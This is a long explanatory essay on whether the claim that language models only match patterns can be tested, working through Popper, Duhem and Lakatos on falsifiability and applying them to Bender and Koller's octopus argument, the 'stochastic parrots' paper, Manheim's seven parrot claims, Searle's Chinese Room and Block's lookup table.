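# Can the claim that language models only match patterns be tested?

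## What the claims say and what would count as a test

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Since about 2020, some linguists and computer scientists have argued that the fluency of these programs misleads people. In their view, a language model recombines patterns from the text it was trained on, but does not reason, understand what it writes, or have a model of the world that the text describes. This family of claims can be called the "pattern-matching thesis". Its best-known slogan, "stochastic parrots" (stochastic means governed by chance), comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues.

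Other researchers reply that systems which solve hard and unfamiliar problems clearly do reason. The argument has gone on for years, partly because people on both sides seldom write down what would change their minds. To do that, they first have to settle which systems the thesis is about and exactly what it means.

### How developers build the systems

Training starts with a great deal of text. A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the example of SmolLM3, a model whose training used 11.2 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The program begins with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour; large models have more than a trillion of them. At each position in the text the program assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure then nudges the parameters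 so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training maximises

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens that the program takes into account, and Θ stands for the parameters. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris". If the program gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, that position adds −0.69 to the total; at 0.9 it adds only −0.11. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer. To write, the program picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text so far and predicts again.

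A system with no training beyond this point is a pure language model. Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller discussed this kind of system in an influential 2020 argument, but few of today's products are pure language models. Developers go on to fine-tune the program, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions with good responses or problems with worked solutions. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the program makes many attempts at a task, an automatic check or a human judge scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This stage trains the program to succeed at the task rather than to match existing text.

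Reinforcement learning of this sort is the usual way to produce a reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. These steps help because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for its next prediction. It can work through a long sum column by column, writing down the carried digits, while a model without such steps has to produce the total directly. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues from this that the parrot image has reached its limits, because reasoning models can "gain information from their own utterances" and parrots cannot. The paper also grants that language models still make claims with no explicit grounding in the real world.

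Van Duijn and colleagues define a tool-using agent as a language model plus a harness, the surrounding software that supplies prompts, calls outside programs and feeds the results back as text. The harness lets a model send a sum to a calculator and copy out the answer. The claim "Language models cannot do long addition" might therefore be true of a pure language model, false of the same model with room to write out its steps, and irrelevant to an agent with a calculator.

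### Three things the thesis can mean

The claim that a chatbot "only matches patterns" may mean that it will fail when given something new. This is the performance reading, a claim about which tasks models will fail. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025), whose authors knew of no earlier quantitative experiment on the parrot claim, tested models on a low-level and a high-level task about physical concepts. The best models scored above 95% on the low-level task but trailed humans by about 40% in accuracy on the high-level one, and the paper concluded that this verified the parrot phenomenon. The gap is evidence for the performance reading, since models could have done as well as people and did not, but it only describes models from February 2025 and earlier. If a newer model closed the gap, the performance reading would need support from another task.

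Or she may mean that the program gets the right answer without really working it out. The mechanism reading is about what goes on inside the program, whatever comes out. Arithmetic shows how much this can differ from the performance reading. Van Duijn and colleagues report a 2025 study by Nikankin and co-workers, who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many local representations that each handle a narrow numerical pattern, rather than with one general algorithm. A program with enough of these heuristics could score very well. Conversely, a tired child who knows the column method may get half her sums wrong. To test the mechanism reading, researchers have to look at the numbers that pass through the program as it runs, and alter them to see whether the output changes as their account predicts.

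Her third possible meaning is "It's a program that predicts words, so of course it doesn't understand them." On this reading, the conclusion follows from what "understand" means. Bender and Koller argued in roughly this way, using a thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on a telegraph cable. They defined meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and the communicative intents behind them. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, explain that a system that deals with forms alone then does not understand "by definition". No exam result bears on a claim of that type. One can only dispute the definition or deny that a given system has nothing but forms to go on. Sugawara and Tsugita prefer to treat a test as inductive evidence, which raises or lowers an observer's confidence that a system understands language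 well enough for some stated purpose. Whoever sets the test then has to specify the skill and the conditions before the scores can be interpreted.

One sentence can carry all of these meanings. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary critical of the parrot image, quotes Bender and Hanna's statement that the systems "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". The first half sounds like a description of a mechanism, and the second can be read as a matter of definition. A reader deciding whether to trust a chatbot will probably take the whole sentence as a warning about performance. Evidence against one reading does not refute the others, so two people can easily argue about a benchmark score without disagreeing about anything the score could show.

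### What a prediction has to risk

The most familiar account of a proper test comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's lecture *Science* (1957), on how to tell science from its imitations. Popper recalled telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that Adler's theory could explain any case. It would attribute feelings of inferiority both to a man who drowns a child and to a man who dies trying to save one. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars near the sun should look slightly out of place in photographs taken during an eclipse. Physicists without the theory would not have expected this, and if Arthur Eddington's 1919 eclipse expedition had found no shift, Einstein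 would have been wrong.

Popper called a prediction like Einstein's risky because it rules out an observation that we would have expected without the theory. He wrote that a good theory "forbids certain things to happen", and the more it forbids the better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes him as saying that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand"; otherwise an ingenious person can always make the result fit. Popper did not think untestable ideas were worthless, and said that much in Freud and Adler was probably important. Likewise, the definitional reading may be a good account of meaning even though it can't be tested. But a model's mistakes can't confirm it, because a model's successes could not have counted against it.

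Failed predictions can be hard to interpret. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out early in the twentieth century that a hypothesis yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and much else. If the hypothesis and the assumptions together imply an observation that fails to appear, at least one of them is false, but in Duhem's words, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to knowledge in general, so philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

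When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to blame an assumption instead of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of Uranus, which strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted. Astronomers kept Newton's mechanics and gave up the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers postulated another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the anomaly stayed unexplained until Einstein's general relativity.

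Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics (LSE), proposed a way to tell a rescue like the prediction of Neptune from an excuse in a 1973 radio talk, printed in LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience*. Scientists do not drop a theory at the first contrary fact, he said, but keep a hard core of central claims and adjust a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses around it. Popper thought that rescues made up for the occasion reduced a theory's scientific standing, whereas Lakatos thought protecting the core was normal and judged the whole series of revisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives his two conditions for calling a series progressive. Each revision must predict something new, which neither the earlier version nor a rival theory nor common opinion would have led anyone to expect, and some of those new predictions must come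 true. A series that only accommodates failures, or whose new predictions keep failing, is degenerating.

Lakatos's criterion suits a long argument better than a single experiment, but he accepted that a degenerating programme might recover, and he set no date by which its supporters should give up. Anyone who wants a verdict within a few years has to include a deadline in the prediction.

### An example: can the model add?

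The claim "The model cannot really add" cannot be tested as it stands, because the word "really" lets a speaker reconcile it with any result. If the model gets a sum wrong, the claim looks true. If it gets a thousand sums right, the speaker can answer that it has memorised them, or that it produces the digits without grasping what a number is.

One testable forecast is that, without tools, every model released before 1 January 2030 will score under 20% on sums of two random ten-digit numbers. A single model that scored 60% would contradict it. Memorized answers could not explain that score. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, so even if each of SmolLM3's 11.2 trillion training tokens were a complete worked sum, the text would cover fewer than one pair in seven million. The model might have learned a set of heuristics instead of a textbook algorithm, but the forecast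 is about performance, so a high score would refute it either way.

The forecast's risk, in Popper's sense, depends on what other people expect at the time. It is very risky if existing models already do such sums correctly, or if most researchers think the next ones will. If nobody expects any model to pass 5%, a correct forecast gives the claim very little support.

Even this forecast leans on auxiliary assumptions, and the person who makes it would do well to fix them in advance:

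- *Sampling.* A model with a true accuracy of 20%, tested on 100 sums, will typically land about four percentage points to either side, so a measured 23% refutes nothing. With 10,000 sums the typical error shrinks to 0.4 points. Models also pick their tokens by chance, so the tester has to decide whether one attempt counts or the best of several.
- *Scoring.* The total has ten or eleven digits. A model that gets each digit right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets all eleven right only 31% of the time. Credit for single digits would give a very different score from credit for whole answers.
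- *Prompt.* The wording of the question may matter, and so may worked examples or an instruction to go column by column. "Without tools" does not exclude a chain of thought, and a reasoning model with plenty of room to write is a different test subject from a model that must answer at once.
- *Tool use.* A commercial chatbot may pass the sum to a calculator without showing it, so the tester needs a version with the tools switched off.

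Suppose a model then scores 95%, and the forecaster replies that it must have had a hidden calculator. That is a good reply if he also predicts that the score will drop below 20% once the tools are off, and somebody checks. He might instead say that the model has learned tricks tied to the number lengths common in its training text, and predict that it will fail on fifty-digit sums. If that prediction comes true, his revised claim is an improvement by Lakatos's standard. If he says only that getting sums right was never what he meant by adding, he has moved from the performance reading to one of the others. He is entitled to do that, provided he admits that the forecast failed and says what the new claim rules out. Whether critics of language models have made a habit of changing their claims without admitting a failed forecast is a historical question that has to be settled from their dated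 statements.

People who say that models reason must also say what results would count against their claim. "It reasons" can be as untestable as "it cannot really add" if every right answer counts as proof and every wrong one is excused because humans slip up too or the next version will fix it. Addition allows a stricter version of the claim. If a model that scores 95% on ten-digit sums is using a general procedure, with a small and constant chance of error at each digit, it should score about 91% on twenty-digit sums. A score of 10% would count heavily against the claim. Defenders could still blame something else, such as a limit on how much the model may write, but they would then have to predict that the score recovers when the tester lifts the limit.

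This side of the dispute has a protective belt too. *Large language models have learned to use language* acknowledges that pure language models appear unable to say outright whether a sentence is grammatical, which seems to conflict with its title. It answers that children also use language in sophisticated ways before they can make such judgments, and that the probabilities a model assigns to sentences can indicate which ones are grammatical. This answer has substance because it draws on independent facts about children and because researchers can measure the probabilities. It would have more if the paper also named a failure that would count as showing that a model has not learned to use language.

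## What the critics wrote and what their sentences rule out

Bender and Koller (2020) gave the definitional reading of the pattern-matching thesis its fullest statement in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), which also contains predictions. They objected to researchers crediting programs such as Google's BERT with "understanding" sentences, which they thought confused the form of language with its meaning. The "stochastic parrots" paper followed a year later. Observations could contradict some sentences in each paper but not others.

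### The definition and the octopus

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where E contains the expressions of a language and I the communicative intents that people can evoke with them. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. For example, a host who closes the window when a dinner guest remarks "It's cold in here" has understood the guest.

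Expressions also have a standing meaning, which is the same whoever uses them. A listener combines it with what she knows about the situation. If a photographer asks her to "do a Napoleon", she has to work out that he wants her to pose with one hand inside her coat. A program trained only on text is given the expressions, but not the speakers' intents or the things they refer to, such as coats and windows. Bender and Koller conclude that text alone doesn't give it enough information to learn either kind of meaning.

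They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, and it answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she gives the reply its meaning. Finally, a bear attacks her. She has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller write that it would fail the Turing test at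 this point if the bear did not eat A before she noticed the deception. In that test, a judge exchanging written messages has to tell a machine from a person.

The philosopher John Searle allowed the machine in his Chinese Room thought experiment to give perfect replies. Bender and Koller instead write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". This is a strong claim about performance, because they add that the amount of text makes no difference.

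The words "sufficiently sensitive" weaken the claim further because they specify no test or date. If a model passes one test, a defender can say it would have failed a more sensitive one. Bender and Koller also grant that memorising a great many responses might bring "high scores in evaluations where perfection is not expected anyway". Their argument was therefore compatible from the start with a pure language model scoring 90% on some benchmark.

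Bender and Koller's 2020 argument covers only systems trained solely to predict strings. They say explicitly that it does not apply to programs later trained on reading-comprehension questions, because such data mark how pieces of text relate and so go beyond form. They also think a learner could pick up more meaning from photographs, or from dialogues annotated for whether the exchange succeeded. Developers now train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, which look much like such annotations. By its own terms, then, the argument does not clearly apply to the chatbots most people use.

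### Cases that someone could try

Besides the octopus, the paper has two thought experiments with stricter conditions. In one, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, without a compiler or any examples of program output. Researchers then ask it to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on a large set of unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Then someone shows it a picture and asks how many dogs are jumping.

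Bender and Koller call both tests "ridiculous" and say that this is their point, since the training data leave out what the model would need. But the tests' conditions are hard to meet. Colleagues had pointed out to them that GitHub is full of unit tests, short programs that specify which output a piece of code should give for which input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They count this as partial grounding. So a model that ran programs correctly after training on ordinary code would not refute them, and neither would a chatbot that counted dogs after its developers trained it on pictures with captions.

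Bender and Koller's appendices report two small trials with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In one, they asked it to complete a story in which Robinson, chased by a bear and armed with sticks, begs a survivalist for advice. One of the five continuations had him punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another had him strap the sticks to his chest. Bender and Koller said GPT-2 wrote nonsense because it does not know what the words mean. A sceptic could equally have blamed the model's small size, and only tests of larger pure language models could show which explanation was right.

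The other trial led to the clearest prediction in the paper. GPT-2 continued the words "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. Bender and Koller argued that the problem was too hard for GPT-2 and for "any pure LM". The prediction can be tested because it specifies a task and a class of systems. It was wrong, since later pure language models complete the sum correctly.

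Their premises did not require this claim. "Three plus five equals eight" is a string, and a string predictor can learn it from text in which people write it. The octopus would have learned it if A and B had done sums over the telegraph. They probably meant arithmetic in general, because they introduced the example with DROP, a reading test whose questions call for simple calculations, and described arithmetic as a world that the words refer to. Random ten-digit sums would be a better test of that broader claim. Nikankin and co-workers found in 2025 that models add with a "bag of heuristics", which suggests more than recall of stored sentences but less than the method taught in schools.

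### How much of the 2020 paper has failed

Readers who have checked the examples one by one disagree about how many of the claims have failed. On a strict reading, only the arithmetic claim has. Nobody trains models the way the Java and photo cases stipulate, so no existing product counts as evidence against them. What the octopus can do depends on what it overheard. If A and B only gossiped and never mentioned tools, animals or building anything, a clever person in its place would not be much help with a catapult either.

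Other readers think the octopus story makes a broader claim than this. The islanders talk about many things, and the octopus stands for any learner that has only text, including one trained on the whole web. On this reading, a model that gives sensible advice about bears is evidence against the claim. The question about bears is badly posed, since fighting back is right with some bears and playing dead with others, but models answer correctly once the asker names the kind of bear. These readers also argue that when engineers attach a camera or a robot to an already trained language model, the system works well enough that the model must have learned a good deal about objects from text alone.

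The strict reading is right about Java and the photographs. It is too generous about the octopus, because Bender and Koller said no quantity of form would be enough and called reconstructing intents from form "hopeless". Useful advice from a pure language model about an emergency that nobody had written about would be hard to reconcile with that. Standard bear advice is weaker evidence, since it is common on the web. The systems with cameras don't refute the argument either, because engineers usually train the connection on pictures paired with text, which is the sort of help that the 2020 argument allows. Measuring how few pairs the connection needs would be more informative. If a handful were enough, the system must have learned most of what it needed from text alone.

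In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, a language-technology researcher then at New York University, accepts that a system confined to language has no access to meaning if meaning is a relation to something outside language. He notes that only some mainstream definitions of meaning require such a relation. But he points out that the argument alone supports no predictions about tasks that take place wholly in text. A translation program might build a rich model of the world from text and use it to interpret every sentence, yet by this definition it would still be translating without reference to meaning.

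Bender and Koller's predictions about bears and sums follow from their definition of meaning only with the auxiliary assumption that nobody can do these tasks without connecting words to the world. When a model adds correctly, a defender can keep the argument and drop the assumption by saying that addition does not require meaning. Duhem's account of theory testing allows this. But the more tasks a defender concedes, the less anyone can predict a model's failures from its lack of "meaning".

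Bender and Koller described this move in advance, in a passage about translation. Researchers had begun to build translation programs from monolingual text, meaning separate collections in each language with no translated sentence pairs. Bender and Koller wrote that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. In the next sentence they offered an alternative, that it might turn out that accurate translation "does not actually require a system to understand the meaning" of a sentence. The first statement specifies beforehand what would count as a refutation, as Popper asked, but the alternative removes most of the risk of refutation, because a defender can choose it however well the programs translate.

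Good translations by today's chatbots do not settle whether a model can learn to translate without translated pairs, because their training text contains such pairs. Web pages include phrasebooks, language lessons and articles printed in two languages, even though nobody has labelled them as translations. A clean test would need text from which researchers had removed this material, and a comparison with a program trained on sentence pairs. The result would also bear on the photo case, which likewise has two bodies of data and no links between them. If the patterns within each language are enough to match English words to French ones, then the patterns in text and in pictures might be enough to match words to dogs. Whether they are is a question for experiment, though Bender and Koller present the answer as following a priori.

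Other researchers often cited Bender and Koller's paper as if it reported measurements. Bowman's examples include a 2020 paper by Utama and co-workers that cites it for the claim that fine-tuned models succeed by exploiting biased patterns in test data. Bender and Koller had excluded such models from their argument. Bowman calls this "underclaiming" and says that reports of old failures add to it. BERT, released in 2018, did slightly worse than chance on a commonsense test of what a pronoun refers to, while the newer DeBERTa reached 96%. In a sample of ten analysis papers from 2021, none covered a model released after the summer of 2019. Bowman worries that people who run a system and see that it works will have little reason to believe critics who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore the same critics when they correctly warn that it does harm.

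### The parrot sentence, phrase by phrase

Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) mainly to warn about the harms of ever larger language models. Its famous definition of a stochastic parrot is one sentence long. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reprints that sentence above an interview in which Bender looks back on the phrase.

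The sentence begins "Contrary to how it may seem when we observe its output". The authors expect the output to look better than the process behind it, so an impressive answer does not count against their claim. The subject is "an LM", a language model. Bender says in the interview that in late 2020 people mostly used such models as parts of larger systems, for example to choose the most likely wording in automatic transcription. She says the authors felt they were "on thin ice" with a passage about programs that generate text.

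"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in its training data, but does not specify how long the sequences are. If they are whole sentences, the claim is false, because models constantly write sentences that nobody has written before. If they are single words or parts of words, the claim is true of any program that writes English, and of most people. When asked about new output, Bender answered that "stochastic" means the model parrots things back, "but not verbatim". Her answer keeps the claim from being plainly false but still does not specify the length.

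The model stitches linguistic forms together "according to probabilistic information about how they combine". Suppose a program kept a table of which token had followed each run of ten tokens in its training text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible runs, and 11.2 trillion tokens of text contain at most about 10¹³. Most of the possible runs are gibberish, but ordinary new sentences would still often contain runs missing from the table. A language model gives sensible probabilities for the next token in those cases too, so it must calculate them in some other way. The phrase doesn't specify that method, and it would also describe a program that kept track of who was in which room of a story and used this to work out the next word.

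The parrot sentence ends "but without any reference to meaning". Under the 2020 definition of "meaning", this is necessarily true of pure language models, and no output could contradict it. A little earlier, the paper makes a more specific claim, that the text does not rest on an intention to communicate, "any model of the world", or a model of what the reader is thinking. Researchers can look for a model of the world inside a program, so that part of the claim is more open to refutation than the parrot sentence.

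Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line reading by a writer sympathetic to the paper, takes the denial to be about what the text is based on, not about the program's insides. A chatbot with access to a timetable can say whether a train has left, but for Salvaggio it is still only responding to more text. He has most trouble with the denial of any model of the reader, because companies spend much effort fitting chatbots' replies to an imagined reader. He also has doubts about the paper's stated reason, that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, because much of the web consists of people doing that. He answers that the data contain the surface of those exchanges without the intent behind them, which brings him back to the 2020 definition.

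The 2021 paper also cites performance. Bowman objects to a passage that takes test scores as a sign that "no actual language understanding is taking place". The scores came from questions that remained after researchers had used weak models to filter a larger set, and he says such filtering can distort scores to almost any degree. Besides, under the 2020 definition, no score could count as evidence for or against understanding.

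### What Bender says the phrase was for

In the October 2024 interview, Bender says the phrase was meant to make vivid that language models do only the form side of language. She now thinks the verb "to parrot", to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the image than the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind. People who use the phrase as an insult take it to mean that the system "has no inner life, which is true", and she says that she and her co-authors meant this too. The danger she describes is a social one, in which readers assume a text comes from somebody who is accountable for it when nobody is. Evidence about accountability would have to come from companies and courts, not from benchmarks.

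She also says in the interview that when a model's output happens to be true or useful, "that's by chance". According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she told an audience at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024 that one might as well ask a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives the same range of answers to any question. Taken literally, this is easy to test with a benchmark. A program that guesses at random on a hundred four-option questions will get about 25 right, and the odds against its getting 90 or more are over 10⁴⁰ to one. The best models in *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* scored above 95% on its low-level task, so the comparison fails as a statement about accuracy.

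She may mean instead that next-word training teaches models to produce likely text, which is only sometimes true. This is a fair point, but "chance" is the wrong word for it. A model puts "Paris" after "The capital of France is" because the people who wrote such sentences mostly knew the answer. If this weaker claim is right, models should do worst where people seldom write the truth down or often write something false.

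Her more recent statements keep to the definition. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) she says that language models only manipulate form, and in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that there is no mind behind the text. She is now speaking of commercial chatbots and no longer applies the 2020 restriction to systems trained solely on string prediction. Bender and Inie (2026) state the definitional reading openly in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, writing that "even the most flawless execution of a task" that we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent.

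### Seven versions of the parrot

People mean very different things by "stochastic parrot", and David Manheim tries to list them in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026). He distinguishes seven claims and says whether he thinks each can still be defended. The last column sorts the claims by the three readings.

| Version | Claim | Manheim's verdict | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Models only chain tokens by how often one follows another | Dead | Mechanism |
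| Optimization-artifact | Apparent skill is brittle and collapses on unfamiliar material | Ill or dead | Performance |
| Unreasoning | The internal process is the wrong kind for reasoning | Ill or dead | Mechanism, if someone specifies the right kind |
| Frozen | Models cannot truly update their beliefs | Dead | Mechanism; definitional once "truly" does the work |
| Teleological | Models have no real goals | Ill | Mechanism; definitional once "real" does the work |
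| Social normative | Models cannot answer for what they write, so they do not take part in reasoning | Caged and unkillable | Definitional |
| Spiritual | Models lack some non-computational ingredient, such as consciousness | Unkillable | Definitional |

Only the claim about brittleness is mainly a prediction of failure, and Manheim calls it the most clearly falsifiable. He cites research against it suggesting that at least some models develop partly coherent internal representations of the subjects they reason about. He adds that models now reason at an expert level in many abstract fields, such as contest and research mathematics. Neither point establishes how models handle familiar problems changed in unfamiliar ways, and he concedes that how robustly they generalise is still debated.

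Supporters of the "frozen" version said that a model cannot take in new evidence because its parameters stay fixed after training. Models can use information that first appears in the prompt, which Manheim counts as a refutation. Anyone who replies that this is not true updating has switched from a claim about how models work to a claim about what "updating" means.

He thinks that the 2021 paper combined the unreasoning, optimization-artifact and social normative versions, but he allows that it may be unfair to hold a warning about practical dangers to a philosopher's standard. He also notes that its authors have since diverged. Bender and Hanna's 2025 book calls the systems "souped-up autocomplete", while a paper Mitchell co-wrote that year treats AI agents as dangerous partly because they can do far more than parrot. So it matters which author's sentence a result is supposed to contradict,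 and what year the sentence is from.

### What each sentence forbids

| Sentence | What it forbids | System covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020: training on form alone cannot teach meaning | Nothing that a text-only task could show | Pure language models | Depends on the definition of meaning |
| 2020: a form-only system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" | Such a system passing every test, however sensitive | Pure language models | Open; with no test named, no single pass refutes it |
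| 2020: an octopus could not help with the bear | Useful advice on a new practical problem from text alone | Any learner with only text | Disputed; standard bear advice is already on the web |
| 2020: "Three plus five equals" is beyond any pure model | The answer "eight", reliably given | Pure language models | Failed |
| 2020: code alone does not teach a model to run programs | Correct output after training without inputs, outputs or compiler | A model trained on stripped code | Ordinary code breaks the condition |
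| 2020: separate text and photos do not teach a model to answer questions about pictures | Correct answers without any paired data | A model trained on both, unconnected | Chatbots trained on paired data do not test it |
| 2020: monolingual training matching supervised translation would seem to contradict the argument | Equal accuracy, unless translation needs no understanding | Models trained on monolingual text | Chatbots are no clean test; the alternative conclusion shields the argument |
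| 2021: a language model stitches together observed sequences | New sequences, of a length the authors do not give | Language models | False of whole sentences, empty for single words |
| 2021: the text is not grounded in "any model of the world" | An internal record of the described situation that shapes the text | Language models | Testable by looking inside models; Manheim cites evidence against it |
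| 2024: correct output is "just by chance" | Accuracy well above guessing | Chatbots | Failed as a claim about accuracy |
| 2026: flawless performance does not make a system intelligent | Nothing | Any AI system | Not testable |

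## Arguments that no behaviour could settle

Bender and Inie wrote in 2026 that flawless performance would not make a system intelligent. Philosophers defended the same idea around 1980, when a good language program could answer a few questions about a visit to a restaurant. Their arguments start by assuming that the machine behaves perfectly, so no improvement in language models can count against them.

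### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used as his example a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not mention this. Searle wanted to refute what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands the story.

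John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand out in response to the shapes that come in. He does not know that the people outside call these shapes stories, questions and answers. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

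A common objection is that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only part of a system, and that the whole system, with its rules and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules. He would then contain the entire system and still not know that the Chinese stories were about hamburgers. But he would report the same ignorance if his head also held a separate process that understood Chinese and shared no information with his English-speaking mind. Searle finds that idea absurd, his opponents don't, and the thought experiment provides no measurement that could decide between them.

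Other critics suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and legs, or having it simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle puts the man in the computer's place in both cases. In the first, some of his symbols come from the camera. In the second, he opens and shuts valves on water pipes laid out like the brain's connections. Searle agrees that if a robot acted just like a person, we would find it "irresistible" to credit it with a mind, until we learned that a program was producing the behaviour.

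Searle thinks that brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical powers. He calls it an empirical question whether a different chemistry, perhaps a Martian's, could do the same, but he proposes no measurement that would answer it. When critics said that engineers would one day build machines with whatever powers are needed, he replied that they had changed the thesis and that his objections no longer had "a testable hypothesis" to apply to. That complaint is fair, but it could also be made about his side of the argument.

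### A table of every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) attacks the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block imagines programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one of them always makes sense, and storing the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would pass any one-hour Turing test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers.

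Nobody could build the table. If the judge writes a 100-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible messages. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could hold one entry, the table would need the atoms of about 10³²⁰ such universes.

Most of those messages are gibberish, which one stock reply could handle, so 10⁴⁰⁰ is too high a count. Block uses an estimate by George Miller and colleagues that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. That gives 10⁷⁵ possible 100-word messages of five such sentences, which is fewer than the number of atoms in the universe. But there are 10¹⁵⁰ possible sequences of two such messages, and 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations of 100 sentences. Block also describes a smaller machine that stores only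 one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half of the sentences, this machine still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries.

So no physical system can get through long, unrestricted conversations purely by lookup. A program that does well in them, including a language model with a trillion parameters, must work out at least some of its replies. In this case, behaviour and a limit on storage together refute a specific claim about mechanism.

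Even if a model does not rely on a huge lookup table, its mechanism may not be reasoning. Block suggests that a fairly small table, combined with tricks, might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening. He has in mind the tricks in Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. When a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program picked out the word "father" and output a question about what else came to mind about him. The "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and co-workers found in models' arithmetic is also something between a table and a general method.

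The size of the table does not undermine Block's conceptual point either. He is attacking a definition of intelligence, so he needs only a machine that is logically possible. If the definition would count the table as intelligent, the definition is wrong, even if the table is too large to build. He also gives a physically possible example, in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant.

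Some defenders of the behavioural definition add the condition that the machine must produce its replies without a search that grows exponentially. Block answers that this concedes his case, because the condition is about what happens inside the machine. He thinks a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems could be intelligent, and that the intelligence would be its own. He argues only that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. People would have to study a particular language model's internals to tell whether it is more like Aunt Bertha or more like the table.

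### Answering for what one says

Another argument, which Manheim calls the social normative version of the parrot, holds that reasoning means taking part in a social practice in which people answer for their claims. An engineer who says that a bridge is safe has to give reasons if asked, withdraw the claim if the reasons turn out to be bad, and take the blame if the bridge falls down. A chatbot might write the same report with the same calculations, but unlike the engineer, it could not lose a professional licence over it.

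The view is related to inferentialism, the theory that a sentence gets its meaning from its role in inferences. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), even inferentialism requires some connection between language and the world, because "this is a cat" has to connect with what speakers see and then do.

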